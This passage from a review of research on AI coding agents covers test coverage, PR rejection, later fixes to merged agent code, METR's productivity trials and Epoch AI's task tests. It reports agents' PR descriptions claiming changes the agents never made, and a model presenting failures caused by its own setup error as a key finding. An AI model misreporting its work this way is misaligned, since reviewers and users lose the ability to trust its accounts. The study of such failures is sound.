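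In Java, agents' tests often added no coverage because existing tests already covered every changed line. In Python, 74.8% of the PRs without a coverage gain contained new tests that never executed the agent's own changes. Some of those tests might have failed to start in the researchers' environment, but the figure is too large to dismiss. Error handling had the weakest coverage. Tests missed 81% of the added lines in try-catch blocks in Python and 86% in Java, though the Java figure comes from only 43 lines.

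Coverage can overstate how well code is tested because it counts every line a test runs, even if the test doesn't check the result. In the invented file-size library, an existing test for "10MB" would run most of the quick patch's new loop, so diff coverage would be high even though no test included a space. The study doesn't compare agents with people, so it can't show whether people test their changes better in the same projects.

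### Why pull requests stay unmerged

Most rejected PRs, whether written by agents or humans, come without an explanation. Nakashima and colleagues found no stated reason for 69.0% of 545 rejected agent PRs and 62.4% of 109 rejected human ones.

Ehsani and colleagues sampled 600 unmerged agent PRs and could still open 562. Their categories can be grouped by whether the core solution was faulty, the work was incomplete, or nobody wanted or reviewed it:

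| Problem | PRs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty core solution: incorrect implementation | 19 | 3% |
| Faulty or incomplete: failed build or tests | 99 | 18% |
| Incomplete work: missing logic, or reviewers' instructions not followed | 24 | 4% |
| Unwanted or unreviewed: no meaningful human response (228), duplicate (142), unwanted feature (24), setup or trial only (13) | 407 | 72% |
| Other: wrong description, wrong branch or licence problem | 13 | 2% |

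The failed builds could belong to either of the first two kinds of problem, because a broken function or a formatting error can make continuous integration fail.

Many of the unwanted PRs are poor evidence of the code's quality. A developer can start several agents on one task, keep the best result and close the others as duplicates, which lowers the acceptance rate even though the task succeeded. Devin closes its own PRs after a week without activity, and inactivity accounted for 32.1% of its rejections in the sample that Nakashima and colleagues read. Other PRs were experiments that nobody intended to merge.

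Peralta and colleagues conclude from 353 rejected PRs that rejection overstates agents' errors. They found a clear failure by the agent in 35.7% and a workflow reason, such as a duplicate or inactivity, in 31.2%. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason, so the share of agent failures could be anywhere from 36% to 69%. Among the rejections with a known reason, 53% were agent failures.

Incomplete work is rarely the stated reason for rejection, even though half the code changes came without tests. Comments on testing were only slightly more common in rejected PRs than in accepted ones (6.5% and 5.4% of review comments), according to *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (2026). The difference was larger for security, a dominant theme in 5.6% of rejected PRs and 3.1% of accepted ones. Reviewers may have requested missing tests and then merged the revised PR,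 or they may not have insisted on tests at all.

### Descriptions that do not match the code

Reviewers rely on a PR's description to learn what has changed. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, scored the match between description and code in 23,247 closed agent PRs:

score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × type of task.

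Each part is scored from 0 to 1. The scope part compares the length of the description with the amount of changed code. The file-type part is low if, for example, the description mentions new tests but no test file has changed. The last part compares the wording with the task's label.

Only 406 PRs (1.7%) scored below 0.61, the threshold for flagging a mismatch between a PR's description and its edits. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also found that descriptions generally agreed with the edits. The 1.7% is a rough estimate because, in a check against human labels, the score missed 45% of the clear mismatches, and 26% of its warnings were wrong. Among 432 PRs that annotators judged at least partly inconsistent, 45.4% described changes the agent had not made, and 22.0% left out significant changes.

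Maintainers merged 28.3% of the low-scoring PRs and 80.0% of the others. Much of this difference comes from Copilot, which opened 234 of the 406 low-scoring PRs and had only 8 of them merged. Without Copilot, the rates are about 62% and 82%. Because Copilot opens its PRs before it has finished, some of its descriptions may be plans it never carried out. In such cases, the description is false because the work is unfinished, and the false description is probably not the reason for the rejection. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check for empty patches and for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it".

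### Real merges and blind review

A merged PR proves that someone with merge rights preferred having the change to not having it. It doesn't prove that anyone else read the code, that a test runs it or that the agent wrote all of it. Nor does it prove that the work was finished. In *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times as high for merged agent PRs as for merged human PRs.

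This helps explain why real acceptance rates look higher than METR's. Overall, people merged 77% of the closed agent PRs in AIDev's larger subset. METR's maintainers accepted about 39% of the agent patches that passed the tests, but they were also strict with human patches.

Dividing by the human rate, as METR did, removes some of the difference. Agents' pull requests were accepted at 74% of the human rate in repositories with at least 500 stars and at 92% in the matched Claude Code comparison, compared with 58% for METR. The public ratios could be too high because developers discard bad attempts and repair others before merging. They could also be too low because duplicates and experiments count as rejections.

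PRs that someone other than the creator reviewed or commented on match METR's study more closely. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports acceptance rates of 68.0% for Copilot and 61.6% for Devin among these PRs. The agent or a person could still revise the code before the decision, whereas METR's agents had only one attempt.

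## Agent-written code after it is merged

If a maintainer merged the quick patch for the file-size library, its duplicate loop would cause no extra work until somebody had to repair or remove it. Repository histories record these repairs and removals, and several studies from 2026 use these histories to compare merged code written by agents with merged code written by people.

### Survival, churn, reverts and later fixes

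| Measure | What it counts | A high value may mean | But it may also mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | added lines that nobody has changed or deleted by a given date | the code works and fits the project | nobody uses the code |
| Churn | merged code that later commits rewrite or delete | the code was faulty or badly designed | the project is adding features there |
| Revert rate | merged changes that the project later undoes | the change broke something | the project dropped a feature |
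| Later bug fixes | later changes that repair the merged code | the code had many faults | many users found and reported its faults |

Bug fixes are the closest measure of quality, but they are the hardest to count because someone has to decide what each later commit was for.

A line merged last week has had little time to change, so comparing raw survival rates favours newer code. Survival analysis corrects for this by counting each line only for as long as researchers could observe it. The usual result is a hazard ratio:

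hazard ratio = daily chance that a still unchanged agent line changes ÷ the same chance for a human line.

If 1.5 in 1,000 agent-written lines and 1 in 1,000 human-written lines change on a given day, the hazard ratio is 1.5. A ratio below 1 means that agent-written lines last longer than human-written ones.

### Five agents over 90 days

Kraishan's *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares the 33,596 agent PRs in AIDev's subset of popular repositories with 4,027 human PRs from the same period, December 2024 to July 2025. For each of 26,283 merged PRs, Kraishan retrieved the commits that touched its most-changed file in the 90 days after the merge. A PR counts as reverted if one of these commits has a message typical of a revert. Churn is the number of these commits per 100 lines that the PR changed.

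The effect size for churn is Cliff's δ, the probability that a random agent PR has more churn than a random human PR, minus the probability that it has less. It ranges from −1 to 1, and Kraishan treats absolute values below 0.147 as negligible.

| Author | Median changed lines | Reverted | Odds ratio against people (95% interval) | Churn against people (δ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 63 | 6.1% | 0.50 (0.44–0.57) | about equal |
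| Claude Code | 495 | 10.5% | 0.90 (0.60–1.36) | −0.33 |
| Cursor | 96 | 11.4% | 1.00 (0.79–1.25) | −0.08 |
| Copilot | 76 | 12.5% | 1.10 (0.93–1.31) | −0.16 |
| Devin | 61 | 14.5% | 1.31 (1.11–1.54) | about equal |
| People | 52 | 11.5% | – | – |

Claude Code's low churn is probably an effect of the formula, which divides by PR size. If three later commits touch the main file of a median-sized PR, the churn is 3 ÷ 4.95, or 0.6, for Claude Code and 3 ÷ 0.52, or 5.8, for a person. The medians Kraishan found are close to these, at 0.5 and 5.3. Without the division by size, the difference between Claude Code and people was negligible.

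The revert rates may also miscount reverts. A commit that reverts somebody else's change to the same file could count against the PR, while a rewrite of the PR's code that isn't labeled a revert would not. The human and agent PRs also come partly from different projects. The human PRs come from 810 repositories, which contain 9,750 of the agent PRs, but the revert rates cover 23,248 agent PRs. At least 58% of those come from other repositories, so Codex's low rate may partly reflect where people used it.

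Kraishan also searched the added lines of 8,933 PRs in three languages for security smells, patterns such as a password written into the code. They appeared in 2.9% of agents' PRs and 4.6% of people's (an odds ratio of 0.63). Claude Code's rate was 9.5%, but its PRs are much larger. Per added line, all the differences between agents and people were negligible.

On maintainability, Codex left fewer to-do markers and overlong lines than people did (δ = −0.19), and Claude Code had a median nesting depth of four levels, compared with three for the others. The widest gap was in comments, which made up 7.6% of the added lines in the median Claude Code PR, 6.5% for Copilot and 4.2% for Cursor. The median PR from Codex, Devin or a person had none.

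The review records cover only PRs written by agents, and only 5.4% of Codex's. Copilot's PRs received the most attention, averaging 3.6 human reviews and 0.43 requests for changes. Claude Code's PRs, perhaps because of their size, waited longest for a first human review, with a median of 12.6 hours compared with one to four hours for the other agents.

Kraishan concludes that on several measures agents differ more from one another than from people. For reverts, this is partly arithmetic, because if the human rate lies between the best and worst agents' rates, those two rates must be further apart than either is from the human rate. The comments are better evidence, because Codex and Devin resemble people more than they resemble the other three agents.

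The author group explained only about 10% of the variation between PRs in commenting (measured on ranks), 5% in to-do markers and long lines, and 0.5% in security smells. Kraishan's advice not to treat "AI-generated code" as one category is still sound, because Codex wrote 76% of the merged agent PRs in the revert analysis and so dominates any average across agents.

### Are there more bug fixes?

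Takerngsaksiri and colleagues checked whether later fixes repaired the merged change. For 22.9% of merged agent PRs, they found a fix within 30 days that edited at least one of the same files. Two annotators and a language model then compared the changes. Only 4.5% of the agent PRs had a fix that repaired something the PR had introduced. Counting every fix to a shared file would therefore have overstated the share of PRs that needed repair about fivefold.

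Over a period that covers both groups, 3.7% of merged agent PRs and 2.3% of merged human PRs needed such a fix. Within the same repositories, agent PRs had 1.62 times the odds of needing one (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). The relative difference is clear, but it amounts to only about one or two extra fixes per 100 merges. PRs that needed a lot of work before the merge were also more likely to need a fix afterward. Within the same repository, a PR with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds.

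Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed individual lines of code in 182 repositories from May 2025 to May 2026, so their data include newer agents. Overall, agent-written lines were about as likely to change as human-written lines, with a hazard ratio of 1.11 (0.85 to 1.45). For corrective changes, meaning bug fixes, security fixes and reverts, the ratio was 1.49 (1.05 to 2.12). After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines. The ratio for reverts alone was 1.42, but its interval (0.57 to 3.54) is too wide to conclude anything.

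Agents' commits in this study also introduced 1.14 times as many security warnings per line of source code as people's, and 1.51 times as many serious ones. Kraishan got a result in the opposite direction, but used a much simpler search and counted PRs with at least one match.

Each additional 10 percentage points of a project's PRs merged without review was associated with about 6% more changes to agent lines relative to human lines. Skipping review may let faults through, or hurried projects may both skip review and rewrite more. The share of PRs merged without review and five other project characteristics together explained only 6% of the variation between projects. Xia and Miller also found that when agents' share of a project's code was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a commit in the following month was corrective were about 8% higher.

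*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) followed whole files from AIDev and came to nearly the opposite conclusion, that agents' files received less maintenance than people's. Later changes to agents' files mostly added features, while those to people's files mostly fixed bugs.

### Ten changes and four verdicts

A hypothetical project shows how such contradictions can arise. It merges ten changes by an agent and ten by people, each in its own file, and each group adds 1,000 lines in total. The agent wrote a 910-line importer and nine changes of 10 lines each, while the human changes are all 100 lines long.

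In the first month, maintainers completely rewrite four of the agent's small changes and edit 50 lines in each of two human-written files. Over the next five months, they replace 400 lines of the importer because a data format has changed, and edit 200 lines across five more human-written files.

| What the researchers follow | Agent's code changed | Human code changed | Agent's code looks |
|---|---|---|---|
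| Lines, for 30 days | 4% | 10% | better |
| Files, for 30 days | 40% | 20% | worse |
| Lines, for 180 days | 44% | 30% | worse |
| Files, for 180 days | 50% | 70% | better |

All four rows are correct. The importer accounts for 91% of the agent's lines but only one of its ten files, so it dominates the comparison by lines and has little effect on the comparison by files. The percentages don't show that the importer had no faults or that the four small changes may have had several.

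Results from real repositories also depend on the unit of measurement and the time since merging. Rahman and colleagues followed merged PRs in 215 AIDev repositories until the end of 2025. When each PR was weighted equally, later commits had changed 34.5% of the lines in human PRs but touched 88.2% of the files. Agent lines changed at about the same rate as human lines in the first two weeks (a hazard ratio of 1.01), but less often after 90 days (0.65).

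### Nine measurement choices

In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) returned to the same PRs to test how far their own result depended on such decisions. They also applied approximations of five published designs to these data. Four were those of Kraishan, of Xia and Miller, of Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, and of the file study. The fifth was that of Popescu and colleagues, who had found that human-written lines survive longer than those of every agent they examined.

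They separated Devin, which works on whole tasks by itself, from the four agents that developers supervise more closely. Each row below changes one choice. The numbers are hazard ratios against human code unless otherwise noted.

| Choice | Alternatives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How to follow a line | by line number / by identity, through moves and renames | Devin 0.99 / 1.29 (on a sample of lines) |
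| Third-party and generated files | keep / remove | supervised agents 0.38 / 0.89 |
| Unit | line / PR / block of added lines | Devin 0.90 / 1.19 / 1.56 |
| What counts as a change | any edit / only changes to the code's structure | supervised agents 0.81 / 0.72 (same repositories) |
| How to identify bug fixes | keyword rules / language models | corrective changes, all agents 0.68 / 1.37 |
| Comparison group | all repositories / same repositories | Devin 0.90 / 1.06 |
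| Treatment of uncertainty | lines independent / grouped by repository | Devin's code "modified sooner" in 15 / 3 of 22 analyses |
| Minimum follow-up | five months / eight months | Devin 0.90 / 1.70 |
| Who made the change | commit's author / also any co-author named in it | people made 87.7% / 83.7% of changes to agent code |

Some of these alternatives are mistakes. In a manual check, 36% of the changes recorded by line number were real, compared with 99% of those recorded by line identity. Keeping generated files is also misleading, because rebuilding one counts as modifying thousands of lines that nobody wrote by hand. Almost all of these lines were in human PRs, mostly in a single file.

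There is no single right unit of analysis. One Devin PR added 36,537 lines, 42% of all Devin's lines in the data, and later commits changed only 4.8% of them. If every line counts equally, that PR makes Devin's code look durable. It also explains much of the effect of longer follow-up. Requiring eight months of follow-up excludes it and 141 other Devin PRs. The hazard ratio for the remaining PRs stays at about 1.7 even if the researchers follow them for only five months.

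How uncertainty is calculated affects the result for Devin most. A single commit can rewrite thousands of lines, so the 644,177 lines amount to far fewer independent observations. Treating the lines as independent gives a 95% interval of 0.88 to 0.91 around Devin's estimate of 0.90. Grouping them by repository widens the interval to between 0.43 and 1.89, which is compatible with Devin's code lasting either much longer or much less time than code written by people.

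The researchers ran 44 analyses for each group, each using a different combination of analytical choices. With uncertainty grouped by repository, the supervised agents' code lasted longer than human code in 24 analyses and for less time in one. Most of this difference comes from Copilot, whose lines had a hazard ratio of 0.65 (0.46 to 0.95) against human lines in the same repositories. For Devin, 40 of the 44 analyses showed no difference. But only 31 repositories contained code by both Devin and people, so a comparison within them could reliably detect only a difference of roughly threefold or larger.

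Changing a single choice in the analysis also changed each published result that could be compared. The differences in churn that Kraishan reported disappeared once the analysis accounted for the repository. When the researchers limited Popescu and colleagues' design to comparisons within the same repositories, only Copilot's code differed from human-written code. Copilot's code lasted longer, which is the opposite of the published result.

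Xia and Miller's result for corrective changes reversed when keyword rules classified the commits, though neither version was statistically significant on these data. The reversal is a reason for caution but doesn't refute their result, because the keyword rules were a less reliable classifier. Xia and Miller's own classifier combined rules with a language model and agreed closely with one researcher's labels for 100 commits (κ = 0.94), while the keyword rules in the re-run agreed with human labels much less well (κ = 0.38). Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also found more fixes when they compared the changes themselves, so agents' code seems likely to get somewhat more repair work. But the intervals in both studies begin only just above 1, so the excess could be small.

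Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that agents opened 69.6% of the verified fixes to their own PRs, whereas Rahman and colleagues found that people made nearly nine in ten of all the commits that changed agents' lines. These findings can both be true because quick repairs are a small part of later work. Devin changed its own code a median of 2.8 days after the merge, often to continue the same task, while Copilot changed its own after a median of 42 days.

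### Older agents and uncertain authors

Repository histories can show how often and how soon projects changed merged code again, and usually whose account made the change. They are less useful for judging the quality of today's agents, because AIDev stops in August 2025, and Xia and Miller's data, which run to May 2026, combine all agents and model versions. Researchers also cannot simply extend the older samples. Between January and June 2026, Devin opened PRs in only 6 of the 215 repositories that Rahman and colleagues had studied.

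The follow-up is also short for code that may stay in use for years. It lasted 30 days for the verified fixes, 90 days for Kraishan's reverts and between 5 and 12 months for the lines from AIDev. A design that makes the code difficult to extend a third or fourth time could easily go unnoticed in that time.

The comparisons of later changes to agents' and people's code all leave out rejected work. Maintainers reject agents' PRs more often than people's, so the agent code that gets merged has been selected more strictly, which probably biases the comparisons in agents' favour. People may also give agents easier or more isolated tasks, which would lower churn regardless of the code's quality.

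Unmarked AI use makes the human and agent groups look more alike than they are. Rahman and colleagues checked 200 PRs listed as human and estimated that 5.5% contained visible signs that an AI tool had written the code or the description. That estimate excludes local AI use that leaves no trace. Codex doesn't sign its commits, so its work often can't be separated from its user's corrections.

Even an accurate count of later changes is a poor measure of how much work they took. A bug fix may take a minute or a week, and the history rarely records which. The history also lacks the direct comparison with human code that Patel and colleagues constructed in CodeThread. Averages across projects also hide large differences between them. In the repository wandb/weave, later commits changed 17% of the supervised agents' lines and 93% of the human lines, while in lyqht/mini-qr they changed 73% of the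 agents' lines and 1% of the human lines.

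## Trials with working developers and tests against an employer's standard

To find out whether an agent saves time, researchers have to time developers from the start of a task until the result is acceptable. Employers and clients apply a related test when deciding whether they can use an agent's work without changes.

### What finishing costs

The time an agent saves on a task is

time saved = writing time avoided − (prompting + waiting + checking + repairing + integrating).

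The writing time avoided is the time the developer would have needed to do the same work by hand. Integrating means fitting the change into the project, for example by resolving conflicts with other changes and answering reviewers. Waiting counts only if the developer does nothing useful in the meantime.

Suppose an agent writes a feature that works but lacks tests and documentation. The invented figures below are in minutes.

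| | Patch used | Same patch, developer knows the code well | Patch discarded after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing time avoided | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Prompting and waiting | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Checking | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Repairing | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Integrating | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Time saved | 15 | −5 | −20 |

The same patch saves one developer 15 minutes but delays the other by five, because the second could have written the code faster. In practice, the second developer would probably also check and repair the patch faster. Discarded patches also waste time. If the first developer has to discard every second patch, they lose an average of 2.5 minutes per attempt.

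### METR's trial in early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. Its results are now dated. The developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The 16 developers worked on large, mature open-source projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code and 23,000 stars on GitHub. They had contributed to their projects for five years on average and had made about 1,500 commits each. METR paid them $150 an hour. Each task went through the same steps:

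1. The developer proposed a real issue from the project, and split up any that would take longer than two hours.
2. The developer forecast how long the issue would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI.
4. The developer did the work, submitted a pull request and made the changes that reviewers requested.
5. The developer reported the time spent before and after the review.

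When the coin flip allowed AI, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Otherwise they had to do without generative AI, including autocomplete based on language models. They completed 246 issues, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The researchers then estimated

effect = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1.

Issues took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The raw averages differ by 34%, but the issues in the AI group happened to be slightly harder according to the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% corrects for that. Because the lower end of the interval is close to zero, the trial is good evidence that these tools did not make these developers much faster, but weaker evidence of how much the tools slowed them down.

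Nearly everyone had expected the opposite. The last column applies each figure to an issue that takes two hours without AI.

| | Change in time with AI | Two-hour issue would take |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% | 73 min |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% | 74 min |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 91 min |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% | 96 min |
| Measured | +19% | 143 min |

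The developers were fairly good at predicting which issues would take longer. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without. But they were wrong about the effect of AI, and weeks of using it on their own code hardly changed their minds. Surveys that ask developers how much time AI saves them can therefore be wrong even about whether it speeds them up or slows them down.

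### Trials with an easier finish line

Earlier trials had mostly found that AI made programmers faster. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues asked programmers to write a basic web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible, and let them see the automatic tests it had to pass. Those using GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as people typed, were 56% faster. In a trial inside a company, Paradis and colleagues (2024) found a speed-up of 21%, also on a set task.

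The web server counted as finished when it passed the tests, so the 56% is the time saved in reaching a proof of concept. METR's developers had to satisfy the reviewers of a demanding project. That difference could explain some of the gap between the two results, but the tools, the tasks and the programmers' knowledge of the code also differed.

Other studies counted what developers produced in their ordinary jobs. Becker and colleagues cite increases of 14% to 51% in lines of code, commits or pull requests. They object that AI can raise all of these without anyone getting more done, since developers may write wordier code or split one change into several pull requests.

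The trial's data show how misleading a count of lines of code can be. In the AI group, developers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work. If the work also took 19% longer, they wrote roughly 24% more lines per hour actually worked (1.47 ÷ 1.19 = 1.24). Measuring productivity in lines per hour would therefore have shown a gain, even though issues took longer.

### How much of the slowdown came from unfinished output?

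The researchers examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown, using screen recordings, interviews and comparisons between groups of issues. They found some evidence for five: too much optimism about AI, developers' familiarity with the code, the size and complexity of the projects, unreliable AI output, and unwritten knowledge that the AI did not use.

Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up its code. In the labelled recordings, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. If an issue takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, those shares come to about 11 and 5 minutes. Removing both would still leave the AI group about 3% slower. But some of the repair work may be counted under other categories, because a developer who rewrites an agent's function by hand is also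 writing code.

Missing tests and documentation probably weren't enough on their own to cause a slowdown, since the test-passing patches in METR's first review needed far less repair time than the original work had taken. But most of that agent's attempts failed the tests. Patches that developers had to discard or rebuild are more likely to have caused large losses of time than working patches that lacked documentation.

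The submitted pull requests were of similar quality in both groups, and developers spent about the same time on them after review. Developers evidently finished the AI's work before submitting it, so the extra time came mainly before review.

The strongest rival explanation is the developers' familiarity with the code. The slowdown was larger on issues they knew more about, and they said their experience made it hard for AI to help them. In the invented example, the same patch saves time for a developer who knows the code less well but loses time for one who knows it well. Both explanations apply, though, because the second developer would have saved 15 minutes if the patch had needed no repair.

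The evidence that waiting or lack of skill with the tools caused the slowdown is weaker. Waiting took only 4% of the time, and developers disagreed about whether it mattered. Only 44% had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed down about as much as the others. The researchers also saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use, though developers might still learn something important after several hundred hours. An unfamiliar editor doesn't seem to explain the slowdown, since developers who worked in similar editors with and without AI were still slowed down by 24%.

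Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort. They may have accepted a slower method because it was easier, which would be reasonable but would still count as a slowdown.

All these comparisons split the 246 issues worked on by 16 people into smaller groups, and Becker and colleagues strongly caution against relying on any one of them. Unfinished and unreliable output very likely contributed to the 19% slowdown, but the trial can't show how much of it. A trial that gave developers drafts of varying completeness for the same tasks could measure that directly.

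### The 2026 follow-up

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools. By then, many open-source developers had started using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) reports data from 57 developers, 143 repositories and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller, newer and less mature ones. METR again assigned each task at random, but cut the pay to $50 an hour.

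| | First trial | Follow-up, returning developers | Follow-up, new developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Hourly pay | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Change in time with AI allowed | +19% | −18% | −4% |
| Confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

Taken at face value, the results for returning developers went from a clear slowdown to a probable speed-up, but both new intervals include zero, and METR calls the data only very weak evidence for the size of the change. METR still thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, partly because of what participants said in interviews.

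The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. More of them refused to join a study that would bar it for half their tasks, and those who refused probably expected the most from it. Among the developers who joined, 30% to 50% said they had left some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. Some also failed to complete tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one completed none of these. The lower pay probably made these problems worse, though METR considers higher expectations of AI the main cause.

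One developer admitted to avoiding issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. A single task of this kind can change the result completely. Suppose a developer submits ten tasks that take two hours each without AI, and AI shortens them by 4%. The trial measures a saving of 4%. If the developer had also submitted one 20-hour task that takes two hours with AI, the total would have fallen from 40 hours to 21.2, a saving of 47%. (The figures of 2 and 20 hours are one person's guess, and the first trial showed how unreliable such guesses are.)

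Random assignment makes the two groups of submitted tasks comparable, but it doesn't correct for the tasks that nobody submitted. METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speed-up for these developers.

Even that conclusion is less certain because developers who ran several agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent was busy, found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Counting all the hours until the agent finished overstated how much of their time the task took with AI, while counting only the minutes they spent on prompts may have left out some of the time lost to switching between tasks.

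Some developers also told METR that the quality of their finished work, including the amount of documentation and the number of tests, differed depending on whether they used AI. METR doesn't report which condition had the better work. If developers wrote fewer tests when they used AI, part of the measured time saving came from leaving work undone. The trial would instead have missed part of the benefit if they used the agent to write tests they would otherwise have skipped. The first trial had less of this problem because almost all its projects had strict reviewers.

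METR is considering several other designs, each of which solves one problem but worsens another. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop developers from holding back those that suit AI, but would bring back the artificial tasks that the first trial was meant to avoid. Assigning each developer to work either with or without AI throughout would also stop them from choosing tasks, but even more people might refuse to take part, and the trial would need more participants to detect the same effect. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade enthusiastic users to work without AI for a while. None of these designs would by itself keep the quality of the finished work constant.

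### Work that a client would accept

Another approach is to give an agent the whole job and check whether the person paying for it would accept the result. No developer repairs the work, so the test measures only whether the work is finished when the agent delivers it.

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on freelance projects, which include web apps and data analysis but also architecture, graphic design, video and audio. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered for the same project, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The best agent at the benchmark's launch scored 2.5%.

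The newer models also had better scaffolding, so the increase isn't due to the models alone. The rate is a poor guide to how well agents build web apps, because it covers every kind of project and an agent might do much better on a web app than on an animated film.

### Epoch AI's employee standard

Epoch AI tested agents on its own staff's work. In October 2026, according to Epoch AI, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas:

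- building interactive data tools;
- research on AI data centres;
- short research reports;
- research design;
- graphic design.

Only the interactive data tools are software that other people will use. Some of the other work also involved code, for example to analyse data or run an experiment, but it produced a finding, a plan or a picture. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, without human help.

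In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), people graded each model's output against a rubric of what Epoch AI would expect from an employee. The score is the share of rubric items the output met, and at 100% Epoch AI would be happy to hand the task over. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%, and Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every one of their outputs if a person had submitted it.

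The remaining 35% can matter more than its size suggests. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, so someone who only polished the write-up would have published a false result.

The newest results, from November, are in Hong (2026), *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Again, none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre, but that task is research, not software work.

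A model can average 82% on a rubric without finishing any task. As a rough illustration, suppose each task has ten rubric items and a model meets each one independently with the same probability. It would meet all ten in 1% of tasks if that probability were 65%, and in 14% if it were 82%. A model can therefore improve a lot before any of its work is acceptable as it stands, and then finish many more tasks after a further small improvement.

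Models with different strengths can have the same overall result, which makes the tie on the index less surprising. Lee found a similar pattern with the two previous models in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall index, 166 to 164, but trailed it on the software engineering version, 164 to 167. These two models still tied on Epoch AI's own tasks in October, so a lead on software benchmarks doesn't explain the 17-point gap between their successors either. Part of the gap may also be chance, since there were few tasks and few attempts.

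The averages are probably too pessimistic for software. The best models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that needed judgement, and most of the five areas rely more on judgement. However, a data tool for a research group's website is small compared with the million-line projects in METR's first trial.

The choice of tasks also makes complete success less likely. Before the October results, Epoch AI removed a simple chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. If a test drops tasks once models can do them, models will always fail to finish most of those that remain.

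Hong and colleagues note that work that fails the employee standard can still help, but a person has to find and fix each mistake. By the formula at the start of this section, a data tool that meets 82% of its rubric could save a developer most of a day, or waste a day if the remaining 18% includes a wrong number that is hard to find. Output on the chart-making task is already useful enough that Epoch AI partly automates the task in its daily work.

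## Case reports from companies, maintainers and large agent-built programs

A case report describes what happened in a single project. It can prove that something is possible and often shows how it happened, but it cannot show how often the same thing happens elsewhere. People also choose which cases to publish. A company that sells coding agents has reasons to prefer its successes, so its reports of failure are more convincing than its reports of success.

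### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

In early 2026, Anthropic set 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler from scratch, without internet access. (A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run.) Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that each agent picked a task, claimed it by writing a small text file so that no other agent would start it, merged its changes into the shared repository, and began again in a fresh session. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents produced about 100,000 lines of code. The model usage cost just under $20,000.

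Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, is frank about the result. GCC, in the table, is a long-established free compiler.

| Area | State of the agents' compiler |
|---|---|
| Compiler test suites | passes 99% of the tests in most of them |
| Large programs | builds Linux, FFmpeg, PostgreSQL, Redis and Doom, but not every project |
| Starting Linux on x86 processors | calls GCC for the 16-bit start-up code |
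| Assembler and linker, which turn the output into a runnable program | still buggy, so the demonstration used GCC's |
| Efficiency of the compiled code | worse with all optimisations on than GCC's with all of them off |
| Source code | reasonable, but far below what an expert would write |

The compiler can produce correct 16-bit code, but the start-up code exceeds 60 KB, and Linux allows only 32 KB. Carlini tried hard to get this and several other limitations fixed but did not fully succeed. New features and bug fixes frequently broke existing functionality, as they did when agents extended their own programs in SlopCodeBench.

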